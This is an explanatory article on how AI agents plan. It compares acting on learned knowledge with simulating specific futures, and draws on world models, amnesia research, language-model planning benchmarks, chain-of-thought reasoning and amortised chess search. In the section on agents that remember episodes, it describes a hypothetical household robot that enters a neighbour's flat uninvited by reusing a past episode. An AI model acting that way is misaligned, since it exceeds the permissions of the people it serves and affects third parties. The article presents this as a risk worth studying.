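# Planning by AI agents: learned knowledge compared with simulating specific futures

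## What is the difference between planning from knowledge and simulating a specific future?

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses actions and receives new observations in return. It may be a robot in a kitchen, a program that plays chess, or a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) that uses tools to navigate a website. An agent that pursues a goal over several steps has to plan, which means choosing actions based on where they lead. It can act on what it learned in training about similar situations, as an experienced cook salts a soup without thinking about it. Or it can predict what each available action would lead to in its current situation, then take the action with the best predicted result.

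Acting on stored knowledge is quick and works well when situations resemble each other. Predicting what will happen takes more computation and can be wrong, but it may reveal a consequence specific to the current situation. Control engineers, reinforcement learning researchers and psychologists have each drawn this distinction slightly differently.

### Agents, policies and world models

The usual mathematical setting is the partially observable Markov decision process. At any moment the world has a state, s, a complete description that includes every object and its position and speed. The agent sees only part of the state, through an observation, o, such as a camera image or the text of a web page. It then takes an action, a. The state changes, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a new observation. In a kitchen, the position of every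 loose sheet of paper is part of the state, even if the robot's camera doesn't capture it.

A single observation leaves out a lot, so an agent does better to use its history, h, which is the sequence of its observations and actions so far. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a rule that turns this history and the task, g, into a probability for each possible action, written π(a | h, g). The policy is now usually a neural network. One common way to train it is behaviour cloning, in which engineers collect records of competent people or robots at work and adjust the network to give higher probability to the recorded actions. This training doesn't require the network to predict what an action would bring about.

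A world model, in the sense used here, is anything that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. For instance, it might give a probability p(o′ | h, a) to each possible next observation o′, given the history h and an action a. The term is also used more loosely. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that people think by trying things out on a simplified inner copy of the world. It lists video generators, physics simulators and even systems that output actions among the things now called world models. The narrow sense keeps the contrast with a policy clear. Given the same history, a policy gives the next action, while a world model predicts what would follow if the agent took a certain action.

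The two are still closely related. Zhu treats them as different slices of one joint probability distribution over actions and future observations, which helps explain why a language model can do either. Its training text describes what people did and what happened next, so the same network can continue a description with a likely action or a likely consequence, depending on how the description ends. When the language model that chooses the action also writes the predicted outcome, this is called self-simulation.

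### Two rules for choosing

Knowledge-only planning means choosing actions from what training has stored in the model and what stands in its context, without working out each action's outcome first. In symbols, the agent follows this rule:

choose the action a with the highest π(a | h, g)

Some systems draw an action at random according to these probabilities instead of always taking the top one, but that changes nothing important here.

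Simulation means predicting what a particular action would lead to in the present situation, before taking it. An agent that simulates needs a world model and also some way to put a value V on each outcome, given the goal. Its rule is:

choose the action a with the highest Σ p(o′ | h, a) × V(o′)

An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Comparing actions this way is called lookahead. When looking one step ahead doesn't reveal the consequences that matter, the agent can simulate a sequence of steps, called a rollout, in which each step builds on the predicted result of the one before.

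Both rules use knowledge. A learned world model gets its regularities from past data, and the estimate V very often comes from past data too. The rules differ in the work the agent does when it chooses an action.

To see the difference, suppose a household robot finds smoke in a kitchen with a spill on the floor and loose papers on the table. Opening the window clears the smoke, which earns 10 points, but the wind may blow the papers into the spill and spread the mess, which loses 30. Running the fan clears the smoke less well and earns 5 points, with no risk to the papers. The example is adapted from *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents make good use of a simulator. The numbers are invented for illustration.

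Suppose that papers blow about in 5% of kitchens when someone opens a window. Opening the window is then worth 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8.5 on average, more than the fan's 5. But this room is draughty and the chance here is 80%, so opening the window is worth 10 − 0.80 × 30 = −14, which is 19 points worse than the fan. The two options are equal when 10 − 30p = 5, which gives a probability p of one in six. The robot therefore doesn't need an exact probability for this room, only whether it is above or below one in six.

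The result of opening the window is a context-dependent outcome, meaning that it depends on facts about the present situation. The robot therefore cannot predict it just from what usually happens. The 5% figure is accurate for kitchens in general but wrong for this one.

Suppose one kitchen in twenty is draughty in this way and the chance of scattered papers in the other nineteen is about 1%, which gives the same overall rate of 5%. A robot that always opens the window scores an average of 8.5 points per kitchen, while one that uses the fan in draughty kitchens and opens the window elsewhere scores 9.45. The average gain is less than one point, but the gain in each draughty kitchen is 19 points. A test that reports only average success over ordinary tasks may therefore show little benefit from attention to particulars, even when the benefit in a few cases is large. However, if simulating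 took time and computation worth a full point in every kitchen, the robot would do better on average to always open the window, even though this would occasionally scatter papers.

### Particulars and predictions

The example raises two questions that discussions of planning often confuse. One is whether the plan takes account of the particular situation, and the other is whether the agent explicitly works out the future before it acts. The answers can vary independently, so there are four combinations.

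| | The robot does not work out the outcome | The robot works out the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan suits a typical kitchen** | It opens the window because that is the usual response to smoke. | It predicts that the smoke will drift out as it does in most kitchens, arrives at 8.5, and opens the window. |
| **The plan suits this kitchen** | Its camera picks up the flapping curtain and the papers, and its trained policy puts the fan first. | It predicts that a gust will carry the papers into the spill, arrives at −14, and runs the fan. |

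A policy can respond to particulars without simulation because the history h is one of its inputs. If the training records contained many draughty rooms where people left the window shut, the network may have learned to link moving curtains and loose papers with choosing the fan. Zhu argues that a policy that chooses well has often had to learn implicitly how the environment behaves, even though it was trained only to predict actions. An observer who sees the robot switch on the fan cannot tell from that one choice whether it predicted the gust.

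The weakness of such a policy is that it depends on what its training covered. A draught, loose papers and a spill are each common, but training may have included few rooms with all three. A world model that has learned separately that wind moves paper and that wet paper spreads a spill could in principle combine the two to predict what will happen in a room unlike any in its data. This is the main theoretical argument for simulation. Whether current agents benefit in this way is an empirical question, and a large policy network may also combine what it knows without simulating a future.

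An agent can also simulate generically, giving a fluent account of what will happen next that contains no facts specific to its situation. The robot in the upper right of the table follows every step of the second rule and still picks the wrong action, because its prediction describes kitchens in general. Qian and colleagues distinguish foresight, the ability to anticipate how the environment will change, from the ability to produce a plausible plan. The robot's error shows that we also need to distinguish foresight about a particular environment from foresight about environments of its type.

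*Thinking Ahead* (Chopra, Chintalapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialogue assistant that moves from planning from knowledge to simulating a specific future. When a user asks for help, a language model first writes a few plausible next steps that almost anybody with that request might face. The program uses each step as a search query over stored facts about the user. The language model then rewrites the steps using the search results, and the cycle can repeat. In one example, a user is thinking of joining a recreational sports league. The first set of steps covers schedule and physical readiness. The search finds that the user had knee discomfort from earlier running, and the revised steps shift towards low-impact activities.

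On a benchmark the team built for the purpose, this method recovered nearly three times as many of the relevant facts as the strongest competing method. The gain is partly due to the benchmark's design, since the team kept only requests that had little similarity in meaning to the facts needed to answer them, and ordinary search does worst on such requests. The method also recovered more facts than its competitors on two benchmarks built by others. The experiments measured what the assistant retrieved and which answers judges preferred, but not whether the imagined steps came true. They support the modest claim that a generic simulation can help an assistant find out which specific facts to look up.

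### Human memory and imagined futures

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between types of memory. Endel Tulving separated semantic memory, which holds facts about the world, from episodic memory, which holds events a person has lived through. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, gives the example that knowing Paris is the capital of France is semantic memory, while remembering a trip there is episodic. A third type, procedural memory, holds skills such as riding a bicycle. In these terms, most machine learning has produced semantic memory (the facts in a language model) or procedural memory (the skill of a driving or game-playing network).

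Episodic future thinking is imagining a specific event in one's own future. Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, which holds that people do this by recombining details from several remembered episodes into a new one. This would explain why people who lose their memories of past events often also seem to lose the ability to imagine future ones. However, according to the review *Attention and working memory*, people can sometimes imagine how things will develop in a setting from abstract knowledge of it alone, which would be the human version of a generic simulation.

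*Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (2022) describes the best-known case, a patient called K.C. After a motorcycle accident, he could not recall any event from his life but kept his general knowledge of the world. When Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. was silent for fifteen seconds, then said he did not know. He described his state of mind as blank.

In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked five patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure necessary for forming episodic memories, and ten matched controls to imagine ten everyday scenes, including a beach, a museum and a meeting with a friend. On a scale of richness from 0 to 60, the patients averaged 27.5 and the controls 45.1. The patients could name things that belong on a beach, but their main difficulty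 was placing them in a single coherent space, and several described separate images. They do not seem to have lacked relevant facts, because one patient did no better when the researchers gave him pictures, sounds and smells to work with. Another of the five imagined scenes as well as his matched controls did, despite dense amnesia, so the link between losing episodic memory and losing imagination has exceptions.

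People in this condition still take the future into account in at least one kind of decision. Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2012), in *Future decision‐making without episodic mental time travel*, offered K.C. choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. The value he placed on the later sum fell in an orderly way as the delay grew, and the rate and consistency of his discounting were within the range of the controls. Yet he could neither imagine a use for the money nor explain why he preferred a larger later sum. Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, extended the test to six people with amnesia, including K.C., and twenty controls, with delays from one week to ten years. All six discounted delayed rewards and responded to risk normally. When asked afterwards what he would do with the winnings, K.C. supposed he would "put it in the bank".

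The evidence on losses is similar. Most people discount future losses less steeply than future gains, and some psychologists had thought this was because people vividly imagine dreading the wait. Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024), in *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus*, found the difference intact in six amnesic patients. They suggest that it comes from semantic future thinking, since a person can know that waiting for bad news is unpleasant without picturing any particular wait. With six patients, the study could reliably detect only large group differences, so imagined episodes may still make a smaller contribution.

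The evidence for such a contribution is mixed. Healthy people become more patient after an experimenter has them imagine a personal future event. Kwan found that most of the amnesic cases still showed this effect, but Palombo and colleagues (2015), cited by Patt and colleagues, found that amnesic patients did not.

For planning, the choice of task matters more than the disagreement. A hundred dollars in a year is much the same whoever receives it and wherever they are, so someone who knows in general what money is good for and how tiresome waiting is has most of what the decision requires. Kwan similarly concludes that these tasks rely mainly on semantic knowledge. The patients' normal choices are good evidence that a person can take the future into account without imagining a specific scene, but they don't show that the same person would notice the papers by the window.

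### Model-free and model-based control

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from rewards, the two decision rules are called model-free and model-based. A model-free method learns a policy, or an estimate of how good each action is, directly from experience. A model-based method uses a predictive model of the environment and can evaluate candidate actions by simulating what would follow from them. Psychologists have adopted both terms, and one of their experiments shows how far the two methods can diverge after a single reward.

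In this experiment, the two-step task, a player first chooses between two spaceships. One flies to a purple planet on 70% of trips and to a red planet on the other 30%, and the other ship has the reverse odds. On the planet, the player chooses one of two aliens, each of which gives a reward with a probability that drifts slowly over time. Suppose the player takes the ship that usually goes to purple, lands on red instead, and gets a reward. A model-free learner tends to choose the same ship again because it led to a reward. A model-based learner works out that the reward came from red and that the other ship is more likely to go there. If a visit to red is worth 1 and a visit to purple 0, the model-based learner values the first ship at 0.3 and the other at 0.7.

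Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, gave 200 trials of this task to 19 people who had lost part of the hippocampus on one side in epilepsy surgery, and to 19 healthy controls. The controls mixed the two strategies about evenly, while the patients favoured the model-free one. The patients' planning impairment was related to how much of the right hippocampus had been removed, even after controlling for total lesion size. The group difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and the surgery also removed neighbouring tissue. Still, the finding limits what we can conclude from K.C.'s results with money, because choosing a spaceship requires tracing a reward back through the structure of this particular game, and general knowledge about rewards doesn't help with that.

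The patients won about as many rewards as the controls did. The designers had made the payouts so random that strategy hardly affects the total, so only the pattern of choices after rare flights showed who was planning. The researchers also warn that long training may lead animals to develop model-free habits that produce the same pattern as planning. Tests of AI agents that record only success have the same difficulty showing whether an agent is planning.

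In reinforcement learning, the terms "model-free" and "model-based" describe whether a system works out the outcomes of its actions, not whether it responds to the details of its situation. A model-free network that takes a camera image as input may react to a curtain in one kitchen, and a model-based system with a crude model may predict the same result for every kitchen.

### Agents that remember episodes

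An agent can also draw on a record of its own past. DeChant, a computer scientist, argues that agents able to store and retrieve episodes would plan better and be harder to predict, both for the same reason. On some theories of human memory, people recombine parts of past episodes to deal with new situations. An agent that did the same could plan for circumstances its training never covered. It would also learn things that no training set contains, such as the habits of the people it works for and the limits of its own abilities.

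But nobody could list the building blocks in advance, because the episodes an agent stores depend on what people and other agents do around it after its release, and the set of episodes keeps changing. Its developers also couldn't easily foresee which episode it would use or how it would interpret that episode. DeChant imagines a household robot that once saw its owner go to the neighbour's flat to borrow sugar. Asked to bake cookies, the robot lets itself into the neighbour's flat. It never understood that the neighbour had given permission, which is a precondition, meaning a fact that must hold for the action to be acceptable.

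In the sugar case, the robot has very specific knowledge about one owner, one neighbour and one afternoon, but it is acting on a different afternoon. Stored episodes give an agent more to reason from. To use one safely, though, the agent must still establish which parts of it hold now, either through a well-trained policy or by explicitly predicting what the neighbour will do.

DeChant argues from human psychology and reports no experiment of his own. The closest empirical support is the finding that examples placed in a language model's context can override behaviour its developers trained into it. He suggests that recalled episodes might do the same by accident. He also sees an advantage for control, because the record of an agent's past exists in one place, while facts about the world are hard to keep from an agent with internet access. If designers store that record in a form that people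 can read and detach from the rest of the system, but that the agent cannot edit, a user could delete the visit to the neighbour before the robot uses it to plan.

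## How well do language models plan when they are given no simulator?

A language model's plan can sound plausible but include a step that won't work, so testers have to check every step against the situation. This is hard in a real kitchen, where nobody has written down all the rules. Most of the evidence therefore comes from classical planning tasks, which are set in small artificial worlds with complete rules, where a program can check whether a plan works.

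### Planning tasks that a program can check

A classical planning task consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, and it has effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. Write γ(s, a) for the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Starting from the initial state s₀, a plan of T actions produces a chain of states:

sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ), for t = 1, 2, …, T

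A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold in the state where the agent takes it, and the goal holds in the final state. Researchers usually write planning tasks in a formal language called the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A program called VAL checks a plan by simulating its actions in order, and reports the first one whose preconditions fail. Programs called classical planners find plans by searching through the states that the task's rules allow.

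The function γ is a world model without any uncertainty. In the test, the language model's prompt contains the initial state and the rules behind γ, but the language model has no program that applies those rules. The prompt contains all the information it needs, but it is an open question whether the language model works out the intermediate states.

The best-known test world is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm moves blocks one at a time. It has four actions:

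| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table, nothing is on x, the arm is empty | The arm holds x |
| Put down x | The arm holds x | x is on the table, the arm is empty |
| Stack x on y | The arm holds x, nothing is on y | x is on y, the arm is empty |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, nothing is on x, the arm is empty | The arm holds x, nothing is on y |

Suppose block C stands on block A, and block B stands next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest valid plan has six steps:

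1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The usual way to put A on B is to pick up A and place it there. In this arrangement, the arm can't pick up A because C is in the way. Moving C aside and then stacking A on B doesn't help much either, since the arm would have to take A off again before it could move B. The order of the steps depends on where the blocks are.

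### What renaming the actions tests

PlanBench, a benchmark from Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues (2023), also includes a version of these tasks called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the name of each action and relation with an unrelated word. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: "pick up" becomes "attack", and "on" becomes "craves". If the other names change similarly, the task above might start with C craving A, and its solution might be "forgive C from A, salute C, attack B, lend B to C, attack A, lend A to B".

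The prompt still states all the rules, the solution still takes six steps, and a classical planner solves the task exactly as before. However, the model's training text about stacking things is no longer obviously useful. A model that derives its plan from the stated rules should do about as well as it did with the normal names, while one that relies on familiar phrases should do much worse.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B model the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the names replaced by meaningless strings. It solved 67.5% of the tasks with normal names and 40% with every name replaced. Forty tasks are too few to tell neighbouring levels apart, but the overall drop is large, and only the vocabulary changed. The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more actions that were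 malformed or that the state did not allow.

The renaming test has two weaknesses. First, the new words carry meanings of their own, which can mislead the model, so a drop in accuracy may overstate how much it depended on familiarity. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 15 vocabularies on QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, and its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the words formed a different coherent story, such as planting and harvesting. Second, a model may recognise the original task despite the new names, so a small drop may understate its dependence on familiarity. When the names were random strings, QwQ-32B recognised the task as Blocksworld and translated it back. It then needed about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000.

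### Early hopes and the first controlled tests

The first results were promising. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Wenlong Huang and colleagues (2022) found that large language models could break household tasks such as making breakfast into sensible steps without further training. Many of those steps didn't match any action available in the simulated household, so the team added a method for translating them into permitted actions. Still, it seemed that a robot might be able to use plans from a model trained on text about what people usually do.

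Valmeekam belonged to Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which spent the next two years formally checking such plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the group's findings. The plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially after renaming. Asking for a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, helped in Blocksworld only when the prompt was narrowly tailored to the problem. Asking a model to criticise its own plans made them worse, but feedback from a reliable checking program improved them.

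In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models can't plan but can help by proposing plans for other programs to check. They argue that a model retrieves something resembling the plans in its training text rather than deriving a plan from the rules.

Models of that generation fit the description fairly well. On 300 four-block tasks, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that changing the vocabulary cut the success rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 40% to 2% and that of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 38% to zero. Success therefore depended on wording, but the models didn't necessarily look up whole plans. A model could also assemble a new plan from familiar pieces and be unable to use those pieces when their names change. On the same tasks, QwQ-32B, which its developers had trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 96% to 35%. That drop is also steep, but 35%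 is far higher than retrieval would predict.

### Present models

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used a much harder test than PlanBench, whose Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and shortest solutions of at most 16 steps. The new tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. A domain is one set of rules, such as Blocksworld. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, and could use no tools. The validator VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per task.

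| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |

Scorpion Maidu had won one of the competition's tracks. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729. The classical planners still need far less computation, since they run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds.

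When random names replaced the normal ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks, but it wrote substantially more reasoning, sometimes up to the limit of 65,536 tokens. Its reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld, and this could have helped it in those four. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved 141 tasks with normal names and 134 with random ones, so memory of known puzzles cannot be the main reason for its success.

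Language models still seem to rely a good deal on general knowledge when they plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the goal towers from the bottom up. This method works from any starting position (it yields exactly the six steps of the three-block example), so a model using it doesn't need to compare alternative futures, but it does have to keep track of where each block is over hundreds of steps. The models did best in domains with repetitive action patterns. In one of these, Spanner, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Rovers (16 against 31) and in Sokoban (15 against 22), a puzzle in which a badly pushed box can get stuck permanently.

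A second set of scores is harder to interpret. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model translates a task into PDDL, corrects the translation over a few rounds and passes it to a classical planner. As a baseline, the same models planned unaided. On four sets of PlanBench tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved between 97% and 99%, including the disguised tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 49% of the logistics tasks, 33% of Mystery Blocksworld, 21% of a warehouse domain called Depots and 7% of a disguised logistics domain. Its average was 28%, compared with 77% for the smaller and older GPT-5-mini.

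The grading was loose because GPT-5-mini, rather than a validator, judged each plan by comparing it with a reference solution. Three gradings of the same GPT-5.4 answers differed by 6 to 10 percentage points depending on the task set, which is too little to explain the gap. With the planner's help, GPT-5.4 reached 90% on Depots and 100% on the other three task sets, so it could describe the rules and the situation. Without the planner, it failed mostly because it could not derive the plan.

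La Malfa and colleagues also found that a benchmark's reference answers can make accuracy scores misleading. On one set of trip-planning problems, GPT-5.4 scored 5% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98%. The reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure, which lowered their measured accuracy.

### Why an October 2026 study found poor planning

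Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran a test in October 2026 and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, that language models ignore preconditions and miss the goal in most cases. They set 50 tasks, 40 of them solvable, in Blocksworld, two other standard domains and two new ones, which involved assigning internet traffic to servers and patients to hospital wards. When asked for a plan directly, GPT-4o solved 57.5% of the solvable tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash 45%, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite 25% and GPT-4o-mini 12.5%. When asked to think step by step first, GPT-4o solved 77.5%, the best result in the study, and two of the other three models also improved. With so few tasks, none of these gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Depending on the prompt, 46% to 64% of the plans included an action whose preconditions did not hold, and such plans made up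 89% of the failures.

The tasks were no harder than those of Corrêa and colleagues. The study's conclusion describes plans of 2 to 30 actions, although the longest task, a logistics problem, needs 63. Actions kept their meaningful names, but objects had random ones. The task descriptions were in ordinary prose, without worked examples, and the model could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer.

The largest difference is that all four models belong to an earlier generation and do not reason at length before answering. The team chose them because the prompting methods it wanted to test were designed for such models, and it notes that models trained for long reasoning may behave differently. The results of Corrêa and colleagues show the same divide within a single benchmark, where GPT-4.1, which also answers without extended reasoning, solved 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205 with the same prompt.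 In *LexiCon* (2025), GPT-4.1 found valid plans for only 16% of Blocksworld problems with one added constraint, and for no Sokoban problems.

The two studies' findings hardly conflict. Newer models, when allowed to reason at length, solve large tasks on which older models fail. The prompts may also have helped, since a checklist of common mistakes and two worked examples could prevent some precondition errors, but comparing the two studies cannot isolate the prompts' effect.

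One of the October findings was that the older models noticed that no plan existed in only 32 of 360 attempts, an ability that Corrêa and colleagues did not measure. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) suggests that the strongest recent models have largely overcome this weakness. The benchmark has 1,000 everyday planning problems in Bangla. About a quarter are impossible, often by a small margin, such as a demand for 187 units when only 186 are available. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, recognised 99.6% of the impossible problems and found the correct plan for 98.4% of the others.

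Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also let the older models act one step at a time, and the models could ask for the current state before each step. An attempt ended if a model chose an action whose preconditions were not met. The best result was 40%, although a model could have made its whole plan first and then carried it out. The models asked for the state before only about 7% of their actions.

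### Chain of thought as simulation

A model given no simulator may still simulate in its own reasoning. Suppose a reasoning model, planning for the three blocks, writes, "If I put C on the table, A is clear." That sentence is self-simulation because it predicts the result of an action not yet taken. A string of such sentences is a rollout, and a model that writes out two orders of moves and keeps the better one is doing lookahead. The 245 tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved therefore reflect stored knowledge together with whatever the model worked out in its chain of thought, not stored knowledge alone.

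*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes Dyna-Think, a method that trains a model to write out, as part of its reasoning, the state it predicts would follow each candidate action, then choose the action with the best predicted result. Its developers found that better predictions correlated strongly with success at the task. This doesn't show that better predictions cause success, since a more capable model might be better at both.

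Switching reasoning off is a more direct test, and several models allow it without any change to their trained weights. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, asked models for the shortest path through 100 mazes shown as images. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 solved 12 and GPT-5.5 solved 15. With reasoning on at the lowest effort setting, they solved 85 and 92. Without reasoning, both models solved all eight of the nearly empty mazes, so they could read the images, but they solved only four and seven of the other 92. The models' reasoning text typically shows them turning the image into a grid of characters and searching it square by square. They kept doing this even when told not to.

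A low reasoning setting might also explain why GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5-mini in the tests by La Malfa and colleagues, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Everyday problems show a similar gap. Qwen3.5-27B gave correct plans for 19.5% of the solvable problems in *BANGLAPLAN* with thinking disabled and 76.9% with it enabled. Without thinking, it wrongly declared 41% of them impossible. Many of these problems involve fitting appointments or supplies within limits, so the model must do arithmetic and compare options but has few changing states to track. The gap therefore measures how much written reasoning helps, and only part of that reasoning is predicting the results of actions.

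*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) came closer to isolating state tracking. Its agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. A background process sometimes switched a file's lock and announced which file it had switched, but not whether the file was now locked. The full history stayed in the prompt, so the agent could always work out which files were locked. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file were on a locked one, compared with between 1.4% and 2.3% when it reasoned first.

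The content of the reasoning mattered, since a row of dots of the same length did not reproduce the benefit. When the researchers swapped in reasoning written for a history that differed in one lock, the agent acted on that reasoning even though it contradicted the agent's actual history. Notes from earlier turns were a poor substitute for fresh reasoning because they went out of date. In 75 cases, a note correctly described a file as unlocked and a later event then locked it. Qwen3-8B moved the file anyway in 31 of these cases without fresh reasoning, and still did so in 21 with it.

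This agent worked out what was true now rather than what an action would make true, as a simulation does, but both involve taking a state, applying an event and writing down the new state. When a model writes a whole plan before taking the first step, each state it tracks is a prediction.

Written reasoning seems to help with some parts of planning much more than others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with chains of thought on eight kinds of question about planning tasks, using freely downloadable models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers to local questions, such as what an action changes or where a plan first breaks a rule. They did not help as much with questions about all the states a task could reach, such as whether any sequence of actions could make a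 given fact true. Qwen3.5-27B with a chain of thought answered that last kind of question correctly 57% of the time, and 70% of the time when the researchers supplied a complete list of the reachable states.

This pattern suggests that the models are better at following one future in text than at considering all possible futures. The success of recipes such as unstacking everything first also fits this explanation. Much larger models may be better at considering all the possibilities.

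Other evidence suggests that not every chain of thought is a simulation. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model playing noughts and crosses described a board as having two noughts and one empty square, when it had one nought and six empty squares. Its move was still the best available, so the written description can't have produced it. Long reasoning can also help by giving a model time to learn a puzzle's vocabulary. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that as QwQ-32B reasoned about Mystery Blocksworld, its internal representation of words such as "attack" moved away from their ordinary meaning and towards their role in the puzzle. When the researchers inserted these later representations early in the reasoning, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%.

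The length of a model's text doesn't show how much it simulates. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a set of interactive spatial puzzles, the strongest model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which used an average of 319 thinking tokens per attempt. Moonshot's Kimi K3 used about 24,000 and solved 32% of the tasks. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) describes small models that learned to write out the steps of a search algorithm. They often wrote at great length about areas with no obstacles, where almost no search is needed.

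Scores with reasoning switched off are the best available estimate of knowledge-only planning. They can be respectable on short tasks in familiar words, such as the 57.5% that GPT-4o reached when it answered directly, but they are close to zero on mazes with walls. The estimate can be too low, because a model trained to reason in writing may answer less well without it than a model trained to answer directly. It can also be too high, because a network may compute part of a future internally before it starts to write, in which case even a direct answer involves some simulation.

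## Can a network look ahead without writing the future out?

A network that answers directly still does a lot of computation. Its input passes through a fixed series of layers, and each layer turns one set of numbers, called activations, into another. None of this appears as text, so some researchers have searched inside the networks for signs of lookahead. Others have tried to prove what any competent agent must have learned about its environment.

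### Storing the results of search

A program that searches must examine many possible futures each time it makes a decision. Amortised planning (named after the accounting practice of spreading a cost over many years) moves most of that work into training. Engineers run the search in advance on a very large number of situations and train a network to reproduce its results, so the network can later choose without searching. Training on reward can have a similar effect even when there is no search to copy. If training reinforces actions that led to reward many steps later, the network comes to favour moves that an untrained agent could have found only by looking ahead.

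Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well this works in chess. They took 10 million online games between people and used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds per move, this took about 8,864 days of computing. They trained a network with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. In the earlier notation, the network estimates the whole sum Σ p(o′ | h, a) × V(o′) directly, without predicting any individual outcome o′.

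The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorised positions can't explain this, since new games quickly reach positions that nobody has played before. Only 1.33% of the 10,000 test puzzles started from a position in the training data. The team also ran a tournament between chess programs, some of which search during play:

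| System | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search still adds a lot of playing strength. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, is 440 rating points stronger when it searches than its better network is alone. By the usual rating formula, a player with that advantage scores about 93% of the available game points. The network of Ruoss and colleagues is also about 400 rating points weaker than the engine that produced its training scores.

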